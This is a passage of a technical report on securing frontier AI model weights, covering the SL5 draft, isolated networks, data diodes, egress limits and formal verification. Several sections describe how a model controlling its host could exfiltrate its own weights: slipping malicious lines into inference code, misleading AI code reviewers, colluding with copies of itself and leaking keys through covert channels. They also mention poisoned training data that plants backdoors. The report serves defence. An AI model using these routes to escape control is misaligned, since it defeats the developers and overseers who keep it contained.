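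Checking operations one by one cannot rule this out, and checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. For example, 200 approved operations can form about 320 billion sequences of five. Fixing the order of tasks or allowing only verified fused kernels cuts that number, but the SL5 draft lists as an open question whether either method will work for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings. Serving a finished model is the easiest case because the same sequence repeats for every token.

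### What a model could do without touching the hardware

A model that takes over the host computer can use any attack that needs only software. Such a takeover is realistic, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in July 2026. From the host, a model could trace memory use, run approved operations in a harmful order, or exploit an unpatched flaw. Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on their microcode, their lowest level of software, which allowed malicious microcode to load. If the model may run its own code on the accelerator, attacks like GPUBreach also become relevant.

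The model cannot plug in an interposer, open a chip or place a receiver beside a rack. It needs a person to do these things, who might be an accomplice or a technician following what looks like a routine repair order. TEE.fail requires both a device in the memory slot and control of the operating system, so the person could install the device while the model took control of the operating system.

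An accomplice can extract an attestation key from a server at home and send it to the model as ordinary incoming data, too small to notice by volume. If the key service has no list of approved machines, the model can then use the stolen key to forge an attestation, request the data key, and decrypt the weights on a server it controls. An egress limit doesn't prevent these steps, but it still applies when the model tries to send the weights out.

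### When the approved code is the threat

All these attacks try to break into the protected area. Malicious code on the approved list can run there without breaking in, because an attestation doesn't prove that a program is safe.

The protection then makes the theft harder to detect, because the host can't inspect the program's memory and confidential mode switches off the profiling tools that might show unusual activity. A developer that lets models write its inference software therefore has to treat every change as a possible attempt at self-exfiltration. For example, a model could propose a real speed improvement with a few extra lines that alter how the sampler breaks ties. A reproducible build wouldn't catch this, because it only confirms that the running program matches the source, which would already contain those lines.

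AI code review helps only in part. Thiergart and colleagues point out that code can contain text meant to mislead an AI reviewer, and that a second copy of the model that wrote the code may share its goals. Their draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves and requires testing and a signature before any program runs there. Experiments that models write and run themselves belong on confined machines outside the enclave. The developer should also keep the program small enough for people to read in full, and use a separately written program to recompute some of its results.

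### What the SL5 draft asks of chip makers

Several of these gaps are in the silicon, where a developer cannot fix them. The draft therefore asks developers to write security features into their contracts for accelerators:

| Demand | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including compute cores and memory | Someone opening or probing the chip |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host can't override | A compromised host reading the weights |
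| Encrypted links, with host access cut off before decryption and restored only after the data is encrypted again | Tapped connections, or a host reading data at the wrong moment |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if the host is fully compromised | Firmware that turns the other protections off |
| Signature checks on all code, down to single operations | Unapproved programs, including a model's own |
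| An identity key built in at the factory and hidden from the host | A false or substituted accelerator |

The draft suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering, but leaves the exact mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. Two chips with very different resistance to tampering could therefore both meet the requirement. The draft also extends anti-tamper measures to the chip's design and manufacture, since someone who alters the chip at those stages can build in a way around the other protections. On delivery, the buyer should test a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

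The lead time is long because these features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory. Before tapeout, the maker has to decide on the chip's architecture and work out the circuits, and afterward it has to produce, test and deliver the chips. A protection missing at tapeout can be impossible to add later. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change its memory encryption with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do.

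Cost also slows the adoption of stronger memory protection. Intel's earlier protected areas for PCs used stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes, while its servers have to protect up to a terabyte. Goodin quotes Intel as saying that full protection against physical attacks on memory would significantly raise the cost of ownership. Chip makers are more likely to accept that cost if several large customers ask for the protection together.

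The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the necessary accelerators have to be in design well before then. The draft lists whether they will be available in time as an open question. Even if they arrive, a developer will still own accelerators without these features and will have to keep its most dangerous models off them.

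## Isolated networks for training and research

If the weights are on an isolated network, an attacker who defeats every protection on a chip still has to get them off the network. The simplest such network is a locked room of computers with USB ports, Bluetooth and outside connections disabled. RAND accepts this setup at SL3 and allows engineers in the room to run any code on the weights. Nobody may bring a storage device in or out, and at most 50 people have access. RAND assumes that they can't carry much away in their heads or on paper.

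Thiergart and colleagues designed the network in their SL5 draft for a whole company with several sites, since a frontier developer's training hardware and research staff don't fit into one room.

### The design and the attacker it assumes

Six people wrote the draft. They make up the Task Force's team at the Institute for Security and Technology and include Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. In May 2025, the Task Force had about 40 people, according to an article in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). The draft, dated March 2026, mentions 100 in the technical track alone. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head, though this doesn't mean that they endorse it. The draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A company that met all the draft's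 requirements would still need many ordinary controls.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. The attackers have years to work, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. The typical defender is a company close to automating its own AI research. Its best model is worth more for internal research than as a product, so no part of the network is open to the public.

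The design has two layers. The weight enclaves sit inside a larger isolated network, called the outer network below.

| Area | What runs there | Code | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, inference and anything else that reads the weights | Only tested and signed programs | A rate-limited link to the outer network; none to other enclaves |
| Outer network | Staff computers, less dangerous models, experiments that models write | Also unreviewed code, on confined machines | Encrypted links between the company's own sites |
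| Outside | Everything else | Anything | No network path to either layer |

The outer network can include offices in other cities. Links to those offices run through cables that the company doesn't fully control, so the network's isolation depends on encryption as well as on having no cables to other networks. An enclave has to stay in a single facility.

### Buildings and two-person access

Every site, including a small office, has to meet parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that blocks sound and radio signals, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Power conditioning keeps signals from leaving through the electricity supply. People enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras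 and microphones are forbidden. If sensitive material in the room is not locked away, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five levels. Only staff at the highest level may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A room in continuous use therefore needs 336 hours of attendance a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. Someone from the highest level must also take part in approving any operation on the weights.

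A company can't vet these people as a government would, because it has no access to intelligence files. But it can use a disclosure form modelled on the government's, interview references, and, for the highest level, repeat the checks every 13 months. The draft lists as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough or the government has to take part.

### Code going in

An engineer who wants to change the training program writes the change on the outer network and tests it on a less dangerous model. The company then signs the program with a cryptographic key. The enclave's accelerators check the signature and will not run the program if even one byte has changed since it was signed.

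Because interactive coding is banned inside enclaves, a programmer can't repair a crashed training run on the spot. If testing and signing a repair takes four hours, a run on 10,000 accelerators loses 40,000 accelerator-hours, worth $100,000 to $160,000 at the H100 rental prices that Air and colleagues report. A developer should sign a set of diagnostic tools in advance and keep the previous version of each program ready to restart.

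The procedure becomes harder when models write the code. An agent producing 100 tokens a second, at ten tokens per line, writes 36,000 lines an hour. A careful reviewer might read 200 lines in that time, so reviewing one agent's output would take 180 people. Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this work by running model-written experiments on confined machines in the outer network, where the code doesn't need full human review because it can't reach the weights.

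For experiments on the protected model itself, such as a new way of training it, the developer could sign one general training program and let models choose only its settings, such as the mixture of data or the size of each step. The permitted settings have to be narrow, because a model that can choose any training formula can use it to reveal the weights one by one. Some of the most interesting experiments will not fit within these limits, so people will have to review the code for those.

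Better tools might ease the bottleneck, but they are still research goals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked proposals for improving AI security. Research into models that write more secure code came fifth for importance. Formal verification, which would prove mathematically that a system cannot do certain things, such as send out weights, came ninth for importance. Research into how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness.

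### Training data going in

The example model trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens, about 180 terabytes of text, and some of that text may be hostile. For example, an attacker could publish web pages that teach a model to write a particular security flaw whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If that model later writes the company's software, the flaw ends up inside the isolated network even though the attacker never connected to it. NIST also considers tainted data a reason for isolation, and according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, its draft guidance says that AI data centres sometimes need physical air gaps to protect their training sets.

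In the SL5 draft, outside data first enters a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors examine everything a model might read, including images, audio, code and configuration files, with the strictest thresholds for training data and infrastructure code. Clean data moves on, while suspicious data and files the detectors can't process go into quarantine, where people decide what to do with them. Staff also record which version of the detector checked each item, so they can rescan it when detection improves.

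People can't review much of the training data. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the training set contains 40 billion documents. A detector that flags one in a thousand sends 40 million to quarantine, and reviewing them at a minute each would take about 330 person-years. Thiergart and colleagues allow reviewers to check a sample, which measures how well the detector works but leaves most flagged documents unreviewed. Those should stay out, and the developer loses little by excluding them because they are only a thousandth of the data.

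Documents that the detector misses are the harder problem, because even the best available methods aren't enough against sophisticated attackers, according to the draft. Staging is more reliable at blocking outgoing connections. If screened data enters through a data diode at 10 Gbit/s, the whole training set arrives in 40 hours, and no signal can return along the same path.

### Results coming out

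A hardware egress limit controls the link from the enclave to the outer network. In automated research, this link has to carry everything agents write inside the enclave that machines outside it need. At 0.5 Mbit/s, it can serve about 140 agents that each send 100 tokens a second as ordinary text, or about 3,600 if the developer compresses the text to 1.4 bits per token. Keeping the agents' reasoning inside the enclave would raise both numbers many times over, so a large automated research effort can run under a fairly tight limit.

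An attacker can still use the outer network to store stolen weights. By moving them through the link at 0.5 Mbit/s, the attacker can collect all 2 terabytes on a compromised server in the outer network within a year, and then needs only one fast connection to the outside for half an hour. The egress limit on the enclave therefore has to cover the whole period for which the weights must stay secret, even though nothing in the outer network connects to the internet. Staff should also search the outer network's storage regularly for large unexplained files.

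Thiergart and colleagues set no separate cap on what leaves the outer network, which has no outgoing cable to limit. Results still have to leave in some form, if only as a report for the company's board. RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month, with its accompanying review, can serve as the cap.

### Moving weights and other data between sites

Two sites of the outer network can exchange ordinary research data over a long-distance cable. At each end, the traffic passes through two encryptors in a row, each of which encrypts everything on the link. The two have to come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one leaves the other's encryption in place. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000.

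The flaws may not be independent. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same software library, so a buyer should ask both for a list of parts. Each box has to stop all traffic when it fails, so a link with two in a row will go down about twice as often as a link with one. The draft leaves open how to provide a spare path without weakening the protection.

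The weights move between enclaves on encrypted drives after two people have approved the transfer. The developer should encrypt each drive with a different key and send that key by a separate route, only after the drive has arrived with its seals intact. If a drive is stolen on the way, the thief can't read the 2 terabytes of data on it because the developer hasn't sent the key yet.

### Training across several sites

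The design's hardest conflict is between the rule against connecting enclaves and training one model across several sites. In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the weights and works on different data. At every step, each site calculates a gradient, which contains one adjustment for every parameter, and the sites have to average their gradients before they continue. At one byte per adjustment, the example model's gradient is 2 terabytes, the same size as its weights, so any egress limit low enough to keep the weights in would also stop the sites from sharing gradients.

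The next table gives the data each enclave has to send out and how much the developer would have to compress it to fit through a 0.5 Mbit/s link, assuming a step takes ten seconds.

| Sites exchange results | Data per day | Average rate | Compression needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 17,000 TB | 1.6 Tbit/s | 3.2 million-fold |
| Every 500 steps (83 minutes) | 35 TB | 3.2 Gbit/s | 6,400-fold |
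| Once a day | 2 TB | 185 Mbit/s | 370-fold |
| Once a week | 0.3 TB | 26 Mbit/s | 53-fold |

Compressing gradients does not weaken the limit, because an attacker can still send only 0.5 Mbit/s. But if the developer plans for an attacker who compresses the weights tenfold, the limit falls to 50 kbit/s and every figure in the last column rises tenfold.

Thiergart and colleagues mention one way around the limit, though they call the idea speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Sites training this way might exchange their gradients once a day on physical drives. A drive that writes a gigabyte a second takes 33 minutes to fill and another 33 minutes to read. With a four-hour journey in between, the exchange takes about five hours.

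If the accelerators wait for the drive, they stand idle for a fifth of the day. If they keep training, the adjustments that arrive are for a model that is 1,800 steps out of date. Each site also trains alone for thousands of steps between exchanges, so the copies drift apart, and their average may perform worse than any single copy. The draft reports no experiment that tests how much this matters.

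The exchange also creates a regular exception to the egress limit. Two sites would send 730 drives a year, each holding as much data as the weights, and after encryption nobody can tell whether a drive contains gradients or weights. The people approving the transfers therefore need a trusted program inside the enclave to check each file before encryption. Gradients are also sensitive, because someone who has an early version of the model and can decrypt every later drive may be able to work out the current version.

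Reinforcement learning allows another division of work, in which one enclave does all the training and the others only generate attempts, which are text. At 1.4 bits per token, a 0.5 Mbit/s link can carry 31 billion tokens a day out of each generating enclave, and the text can then cross the encrypted links of the outer network. New weights would go back on a drive once a day. The attempts would come from a slightly outdated model, but the copies could not diverge, because only one of them is trained. This looks more workable than exchanging gradients, though it doesn't help with the earlier stage of training on ordinary text, which needs a gradient at every step.

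For that stage, the draft in practice limits a model to as many accelerators as one facility can power. It doesn't define how large a facility can be. Its cable rule requires armoured, alarmed conduits even for encrypted links between buildings, which suggests that a campus might count as one facility. If so, a developer can build a very large enclave, but if each building needs its own enclave, it may not be possible to train the largest models under the draft.

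Secure long-distance links would remove the conflict. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether several encryptors in series could protect a link between enclaves from a state attacker. Such a link would have to carry 1.6 Tbit/s, enough to move a full copy of the weights in ten seconds. Encryption would protect that traffic from someone tapping the cable, but an attacker inside either enclave could still get the weights out through whichever enclave had the weaker boundary. The developer would therefore have to treat both sites as one enclave with a single egress limit.

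### Research that needs the internet

Researchers use the internet mostly to download material such as papers, software packages and datasets. A developer can keep local copies of these and update them through the staging area. A researcher who needs to look something up can use an ordinary computer outside the shielded area.

Live web access from inside the isolated network is much harder to allow because every request sends data out. If agents send a million search requests a day, each 100 characters long, the requests can carry 100 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending 2 terabytes would take 55 years, but a 256-bit key fits into a single request. Agents that have to learn to use websites can practise on stored copies. These copies go stale and don't respond as real sites do, so some tests need the live internet. The developer can run those tests outside the isolated network, using a model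 whose weights it could accept losing.

Isolation also affects how people work together, since they can't take a laptop home or join a video call from their desks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication to change how organisations operate. They think the strain will be greater when a company protects research ideas as well as weights. The SL5 draft covers protection of both, but lets a company apply a smaller part of ICD 705 if it is only worried about theft of weights and keys.

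*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for heads of security, recommends trying an isolated network early. If a company waits until security is critical, its engineers will have to use whatever the security team can put together quickly. The post suggests starting with a new office for employees who like to work from home, so the company can learn which tools are missing while few people depend on them.

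### How attackers have crossed air gaps

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Evidence on how isolated networks fail therefore comes from outside AI, mainly from military and industrial systems.

Most known crossings into or out of isolated networks used removable drives. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malware that reached isolated networks through USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Many ran for years before anyone noticed. Almost half started automatically when someone inserted the drive, and almost half could receive commands and return answers, which staff unknowingly carried across the gap. If such malware hid 50 gigabytes on one outgoing drive a week, it could copy out all the weights in the example in 40 weeks,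 and the part that RAND considers useful in four weeks.

In 2008, the malware Agent.btz infected the US Department of Defense's networks. It came from a USB drive found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. A ban on unknown drives would have stopped it, but not the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The malware used there, Stuxnet, exploited at least four flaws unknown to the makers of the software it attacked. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, and compromised five suppliers first. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or into an engineer's computer.

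Under the SL5 draft, that mechanic would have had an escort, but the escort would have seen a technician with a legitimate job connecting ordinary equipment. Escorts can stop someone from wandering off but can't see what a device does. Diagnostic equipment should therefore belong to the developer and never leave the site. The developer can similarly keep every drive that is brought in and send data out only on new drives written by a single dedicated machine.

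Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks that should have been isolated had about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year. This is one person's figure, and most such events are probably short. But a ten-minute connection at 1 Gbit/s could carry 75 gigabytes, so 27 of them would be enough for all the example's weights. Attackers can also provoke a connection. In one scheme RAND describes, they break an important service and wait for staff under pressure to connect debugging equipment that they would normally keep out.

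### Covert channels across the gap

Malware inside an isolated network can also send data without a drive or a cable by making ordinary components give off signals. RAND lists attacks that use a computer's internal speaker to transmit ultrasound, a disk cable as a 6 GHz radio antenna, and the memory bus to produce a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal. Each attack requires someone to place a receiver within range.

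How much such a channel matters depends on its speed and on what the attacker wants to send.

| Speed | All 2 terabytes | The useful 200 gigabytes | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 500,000 years | 50,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 100 bit/s | 5,000 years | 500 years | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 bit/s | 500 years | 50 years | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 19 days | Under a millisecond |

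RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak full weights through such signals, but even the slowest channel in the table can send a key within minutes.

A developer with isolated networks at several sites regularly sends encrypted weights between them on physical drives. An attacker could copy a drive in transit, return it unnoticed, and get the decryption key out through a covert channel. Daily exchanges would give the attacker hundreds of chances a year. Using a separate key for each drive would not prevent the theft, because the attacker needs only one drive with a full set of weights and the key to it. Tamper-resistant hardware at both ends should therefore hold the keys, so that malware on a server can never read them.

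The building requirements cover the known channels fairly well. The shielded racks in the SL5 draft must block frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which includes both radio examples. Sound insulation is less effective against ultrasound, because insulated rooms are rated for how well they block conversation. The developer should remove internal speakers and keep out anything with a microphone.

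### Testing the isolation

The natural starting point is RAND's test for SL4, in which software inside the protected area tries to contact a machine on the internet. It should run continuously, because an accidental connection may last only minutes. The tests below cover problems that this test does not detect.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every cable that leaves a room | It ends in another approved room or at a pair of encryptors | A "temporary" line for a supplier |
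| Switch one of a pair of encryptors to pass data unencrypted, then turn it off | The data stays encrypted, then the link goes dead | Readable data, or an automatic switch to an unprotected line |
| Try to reach each server's management controller from an office computer | No answer | A login page |
| Submit a program with one missing approval | The enclave refuses to run it | An emergency procedure that skips the check |
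| Put harmless imitations of poisoned data into staging, in every file format | A known share goes to quarantine | A format that nobody screens |
| Compare the register of drives with the enclave's write log | Each drive has two approvals and the recorded contents | More data written than the register accounts for |
| Have one of the two people leave a room | An alarm, and a response in time | Work continues |
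| Transmit test signals inside, by radio and ultrasound, and listen outside | Nothing above background noise | A signal near a door, pipe or power line |
| Disable an important service without warning | Staff use approved tools | Someone connects a laptop |

Assessors are likely to overlook the management controllers, small computers that let administrators restart or reprogram a server even when its main system is off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that an attacker who compromises this layer can spread through a whole cluster. It also notes that inspecting traffic between accelerators is less useful because there is so much of it, so monitoring inside the enclave can't make up for an unknown cable at its edge.

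The last test in the table is probably the most informative, because it shows whether people follow the rules when a sudden failure has stopped their work. The other tests examine equipment that a company can prepare for an inspection.

### Questions the draft leaves open

Several gaps make it difficult to certify a network against the draft. The company's own head of security or a site manager decides whether a building meets the requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives any real assurance. Someone who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to fail a site that has cost billions. A government inspector would be more independent, but private companies can't simply ask for one.

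The draft also doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A separate rack is cheap, but anyone working on neighbouring equipment can get within arm's reach of it. The draft leaves open how much shielding the racks need and whether encryptors certified for commercial use are good enough, given that governments have stronger ones for their own secrets.

Staff rules may conflict with the law, and the draft mentions privacy laws in California and Illinois that could restrict employee monitoring. The draft also has no agreed way to vet people who aren't US citizens. Without one, a company whose researchers come from many countries would have to keep some of them out of the rooms where its main work takes place, or accept weaker checks.

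Shared power, cooling and fire suppression systems are another open question, because suppliers often need outside connections to maintain them. RAND cites the theft of customer data from the US retailer Target, where the attackers got in through a heating and air conditioning contractor. Even if a cooling controller holds no weights, the servers are no longer isolated if it connects to both the supplier's network and the servers' management network.

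## Serving users from an isolated data centre

The network in the SL5 draft can stay isolated because only the company's staff use it. A model that serves people elsewhere needs a path in for their questions and a path out for its answers, and any path out can also carry weights. RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre keeps those two paths and removes almost all others.

The design is for a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs finished models. It divides the building strictly into zones, connects them with data diodes and formally verified protocols, and gives each component only the functions it needs. Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young had presented similar choices in March. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), they started from the losses an operator can't accept, listed the steps of running a model, and cut every step and feature they could.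 They ended up with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site, and a service that may be slow and intermittent. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited upside.

With no network at all, couriers would have to carry questions and answers in batches. Diodes allow a continuous service.

### One request in, one answer out

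The following layout illustrates these principles but is not RAND's own plan. Its parts form a ring, with a data diode on every link. Suppose someone in an emergency control room pastes in a list of hospital beds and asks where to send burns patients.

1. A gateway outside the centre checks the user's identity. It turns the request into a record with a number, a length and up to 16,000 characters of plain text.
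2. The record crosses the inbound diode to an intake machine, which discards anything that doesn't fit this format. The intake machine holds no weights and can't reply to the gateway.
3. In the inference zone, a fixed program gives the text to the model and puts the answer in a second record with the same number. The model has no tools, and nobody can log in from outside.
4. A release machine checks the number and the length. It allows one answer per request, pads it to a standard size and sends it on at a steady pace.
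5. The answer passes through a hardware limiter and the outbound diode to the gateway, which shows it to the user.

The release machine should receive the list of open request numbers from the intake machine over a separate diode. If the list came from the inference zone, an attacker there could invent requests and answer them with pieces of the weights.

| Component | What it passes | What it stops | Sign of failure |
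|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound diode | Requests | Any reply along the same fibre | Light coming out of the receiving end |
| Intake machine | Plain text in one format | Files, programs, network commands | Records that crash it |
| Inference zone | Answers, to the release machine only | Direct contact with users | Answers that a second computation doesn't reproduce |
| Release machine | One answer of limited length per request | Extra or oversized answers | More answers than requests |
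| Limiter and outbound diode | Answers, up to the cap | Data above the cap, and anything travelling inwards | A daily total above the approved one |

None of these components can check what the text means. A request written to manipulate the model passes the format check, and so does an answer with data hidden in its wording. Although each link carries data only one way, together they form a ring, so an attacker can send instructions in as prompts and receive the results as answers.

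People can't close this gap by reading every answer. RAND's 2024 benchmark for a completely isolated network allows 50 gigabytes to leave each month after several people review them. As ordinary text, that is about 22 million answers of 500 tokens, or 740,000 a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each can read 480 in an eight-hour shift, so reading every answer once would take more than 1,500 reviewers a day.

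### How a data diode works

An ordinary optical link has two fibres, one for each direction, and each end has a laser for sending and a detector for receiving. A data diode has only one fibre, with a laser at one end and a detector at the other. Software at the receiving end can't send anything back, because that end has no laser.

A single fibre doesn't prove that a data diode is one-way, because some ordinary transceivers send data both ways through one fibre, using a different colour of light for each direction. An assessor should inspect the parts or measure whether any light leaves the receiving end. Both halves of the diode may also have management ports, and connecting those to the same network lets data bypass the diode. A firewall set to allow traffic in only one direction is not a diode, because administrators can change the setting.

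On the internet, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats the rest. Across a diode, which carries data in only one direction, the sender gets no confirmation, so it has to send at a pace the receiver can always handle and include spare copies. If a request takes ten packets and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting lost, about one request in 1,000 fails, or 740 a day at 740,000 daily requests. Sending every packet twice reduces this to about one failure every two weeks, provided the losses are independent.

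A diode controls the direction of data but not the amount. An outbound diode at 1 Gbit/s could carry out all 2 terabytes of the example's weights in less than four and a half hours. The outgoing link therefore needs an egress limit as tight as any other network's, and the developer can compress the answers to fit more through.

A tight cap is easier to work within if users accept delays, because answers can wait in a queue. At 50 kbit/s, the link can send about 2.8 uncompressed 500-token answers per second. Suppose users normally request one answer a second, but ten a second during a one-hour emergency. By the end of the hour, 26,000 answers are waiting. The last of these leaves more than two and a half hours later, but the queue takes about four hours to clear because new requests keep arriving.

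This matters because RAND recommends these centres for emergency response, where demand jumps just when users most need fast answers. The operator could put urgent requests first, shorten the answers, or set a higher egress cap in advance and accept that an attacker could steal the weights sooner.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves that a program meets a written requirement in every case the mathematical model covers, whereas testing shows only that it worked in the cases somebody tried. A second program checks each step of the proof.

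The hardware limiter, with a largest allowance of b bits and a refill rate of r bits per second, is a good example. Let s be the number of bits sent so far, a the unused allowance and t the time in seconds since the start. The claim to prove is that

s + a ≤ b + r × t

always holds. At the start, s and t are 0 and a equals b, so the two sides are equal. When a second passes, a grows by at most r and the right side grows by exactly r. When the limiter sends n bits, it first checks that n is no larger than a. Then s rises by n and a falls by n, which leaves the sum unchanged. No event can make the claim false, and because a is never negative, the limiter can never have sent more than b + r × t bits.

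The proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they consist of these events. It doesn't cover a restart that refills the allowance, which resets a to b while s stays the same. The claim can then fail, so a limiter with a correct proof could still leak through repeated restarts. Starting with an empty allowance after each restart fixes this, but only if someone thought to include restarts in the model. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes the same point, that a proof can block unforeseen methods of attack but depends on what people write down.

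This proof takes a few lines because it concerns a simplified limiter. A real one also depends on program code, a compiler and a chip, and an error in any of them can break the guarantee. Gekker and colleagues still list a verified cap on what a network node, process or AI agent can upload among their suggested projects. They also suggest a logging system with a proof that its records are complete, which a centre would need in order to trust its counts of requests and answers.

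### What researchers have verified so far

The best-known verified systems are small compared with the software that runs a language model. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) names the compilers CompCert and CakeML and the operating-system kernel seL4, and says that expert teams took years to build such systems. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that experienced hackers, even with direct, privileged access, failed to break flight control software built with formal methods for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That result is encouraging for an intake or release machine, which does one narrow job.

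The evidence is much thinner for the inference zone:

- **Accelerator instructions.** *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that model Amazon's Trainium accelerator. They include a simulator and an assembler. A compiler with a proof that it preserves a program's meaning is still a long-term goal.
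- **Accelerator circuits.** *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) examines access control in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator, but only in the module where configuration requests enter.
- **Inference software.** According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a project called Keystone recently began building software for serving language models with machine-checked proofs. The flaws it names are ones that let attackers shut down a service or breach the separation between customers sharing a GPU.

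AI may make proofs much easier to produce. The Keystone paper quotes its British funder, ARIA, as saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a separate program checks the proof whoever wrote it. People still have to read the requirement being proved, since a model could prove the wrong thing. In *AI with Authority*, one formal-methods specialist reports using AI to build a verified system in five weeks, from an application down to a finished chip design. The paper doesn't claim that others could do the same, and it grades the strength of each layer's verification separately.

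RAND proposes using formal methods only for the components that need the highest assurance, rather than verifying all the inference software. This makes the plan more realistic, but it leaves the largest and most complicated program in the data centre without a formal proof, even though that program runs right beside the weights.

The software is kept unchanged partly because of this approach. A proof applies to one version, so whenever a verified component changes, developers must recheck the proof and often repair it.

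### Whether operators can build one now

RAND says that operators can build these centres today with proven technologies. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers for protections that current accelerators lack and that take years to develop. The two positions are partly compatible, because RAND's centre runs a finished model for a narrow purpose, while Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect training and research.

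Composition attacks are a smaller threat to RAND's centre because users supply only text and the fixed program always runs the same operations. The missing protection on the chip matters only if an attacker can take control of that program.

The accelerator's dependence on its host computer is a more serious weakness. If a malicious request exploits a flaw in the inference program and gives the attacker control of the host, a Blackwell accelerator may not stop the attacker from reading the weights. The release machine and the limiter are then the only barriers left. For a small service that sends one 500-token answer a second, they would let 194 megabytes leave a day. At that rate the full weights would take 28 years to leave, or just under three years after tenfold compression, so these two barriers could hold even after the chip's protection has failed.

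Guards can't detect a component altered before delivery, and newer accelerators solve only part of the hardware problem. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Rubin system provides encryption across a whole rack of 72 accelerators. A copy of the example model would fit in one rack. Encrypting the links prevents tapping, but it doesn't stop approved operations from leaking the weights or make the chips resistant to tampering.

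RAND's claim is therefore plausible for a slow, text-only service whose operator relies for security on the building and its boundaries more than on the accelerators. But the claim is about existing parts, and nobody can infer from those how well a finished centre would resist an attack by a state. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

### The price of isolation

RAND says the design is unsuitable for general use because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the centres for emergency response, national security and pilot projects.

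Limited connectivity rules out live web searches and agents that operate a customer's computer. With fixed software, the operator can't install an urgent patch overnight, so a known flaw may remain until the new version has passed its checks. The operator has to decide in advance whether to keep the service running in the meantime.

Restricted access also slows repairs. Suppose a centre has 1,000 accelerators, in groups of 15 that each run one copy of the model, and one accelerator in 20 fails each year. With visits every three months, about 12 would fail between visits, which could disable up to 12 of the 66 copies. The centre therefore needs spares that the fixed software can switch in automatically. Technicians should destroy failed storage on site.

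### Frontier models on government networks

Governments already run AI models on networks separate from the public internet. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes models with access to IL6 and IL7 environments. IL6 is the US defence department's label for cloud systems that handle information classified up to Secret, and IL7 refers to more sensitive systems. These deployments show that people can use language models without connecting to the developer's public service, but they are much weaker evidence that the weights are safe.

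| | Model on a classified network | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of isolation | Keep government information in | Protect the weights, algorithms and inference data |
| Users | On the same network | Outside the zones that hold the weights |
| Limit on what leaves the model's servers | Not implied by the network's classification | Necessary at the outgoing diode |

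*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped models on the grounds of the privacy, security and sovereignty of users' data. A network can protect that data well and still let any administrator copy the weights from a server to a drive. An operator that wants to protect the weights too needs a second boundary around the model's servers.

Running a model with openly published weights on a disconnected network doesn't show that the network can keep weights secret, because anyone can download those weights elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) lists partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, including Lockheed Martin's with Meta, which has openly published the weights of many of its models.

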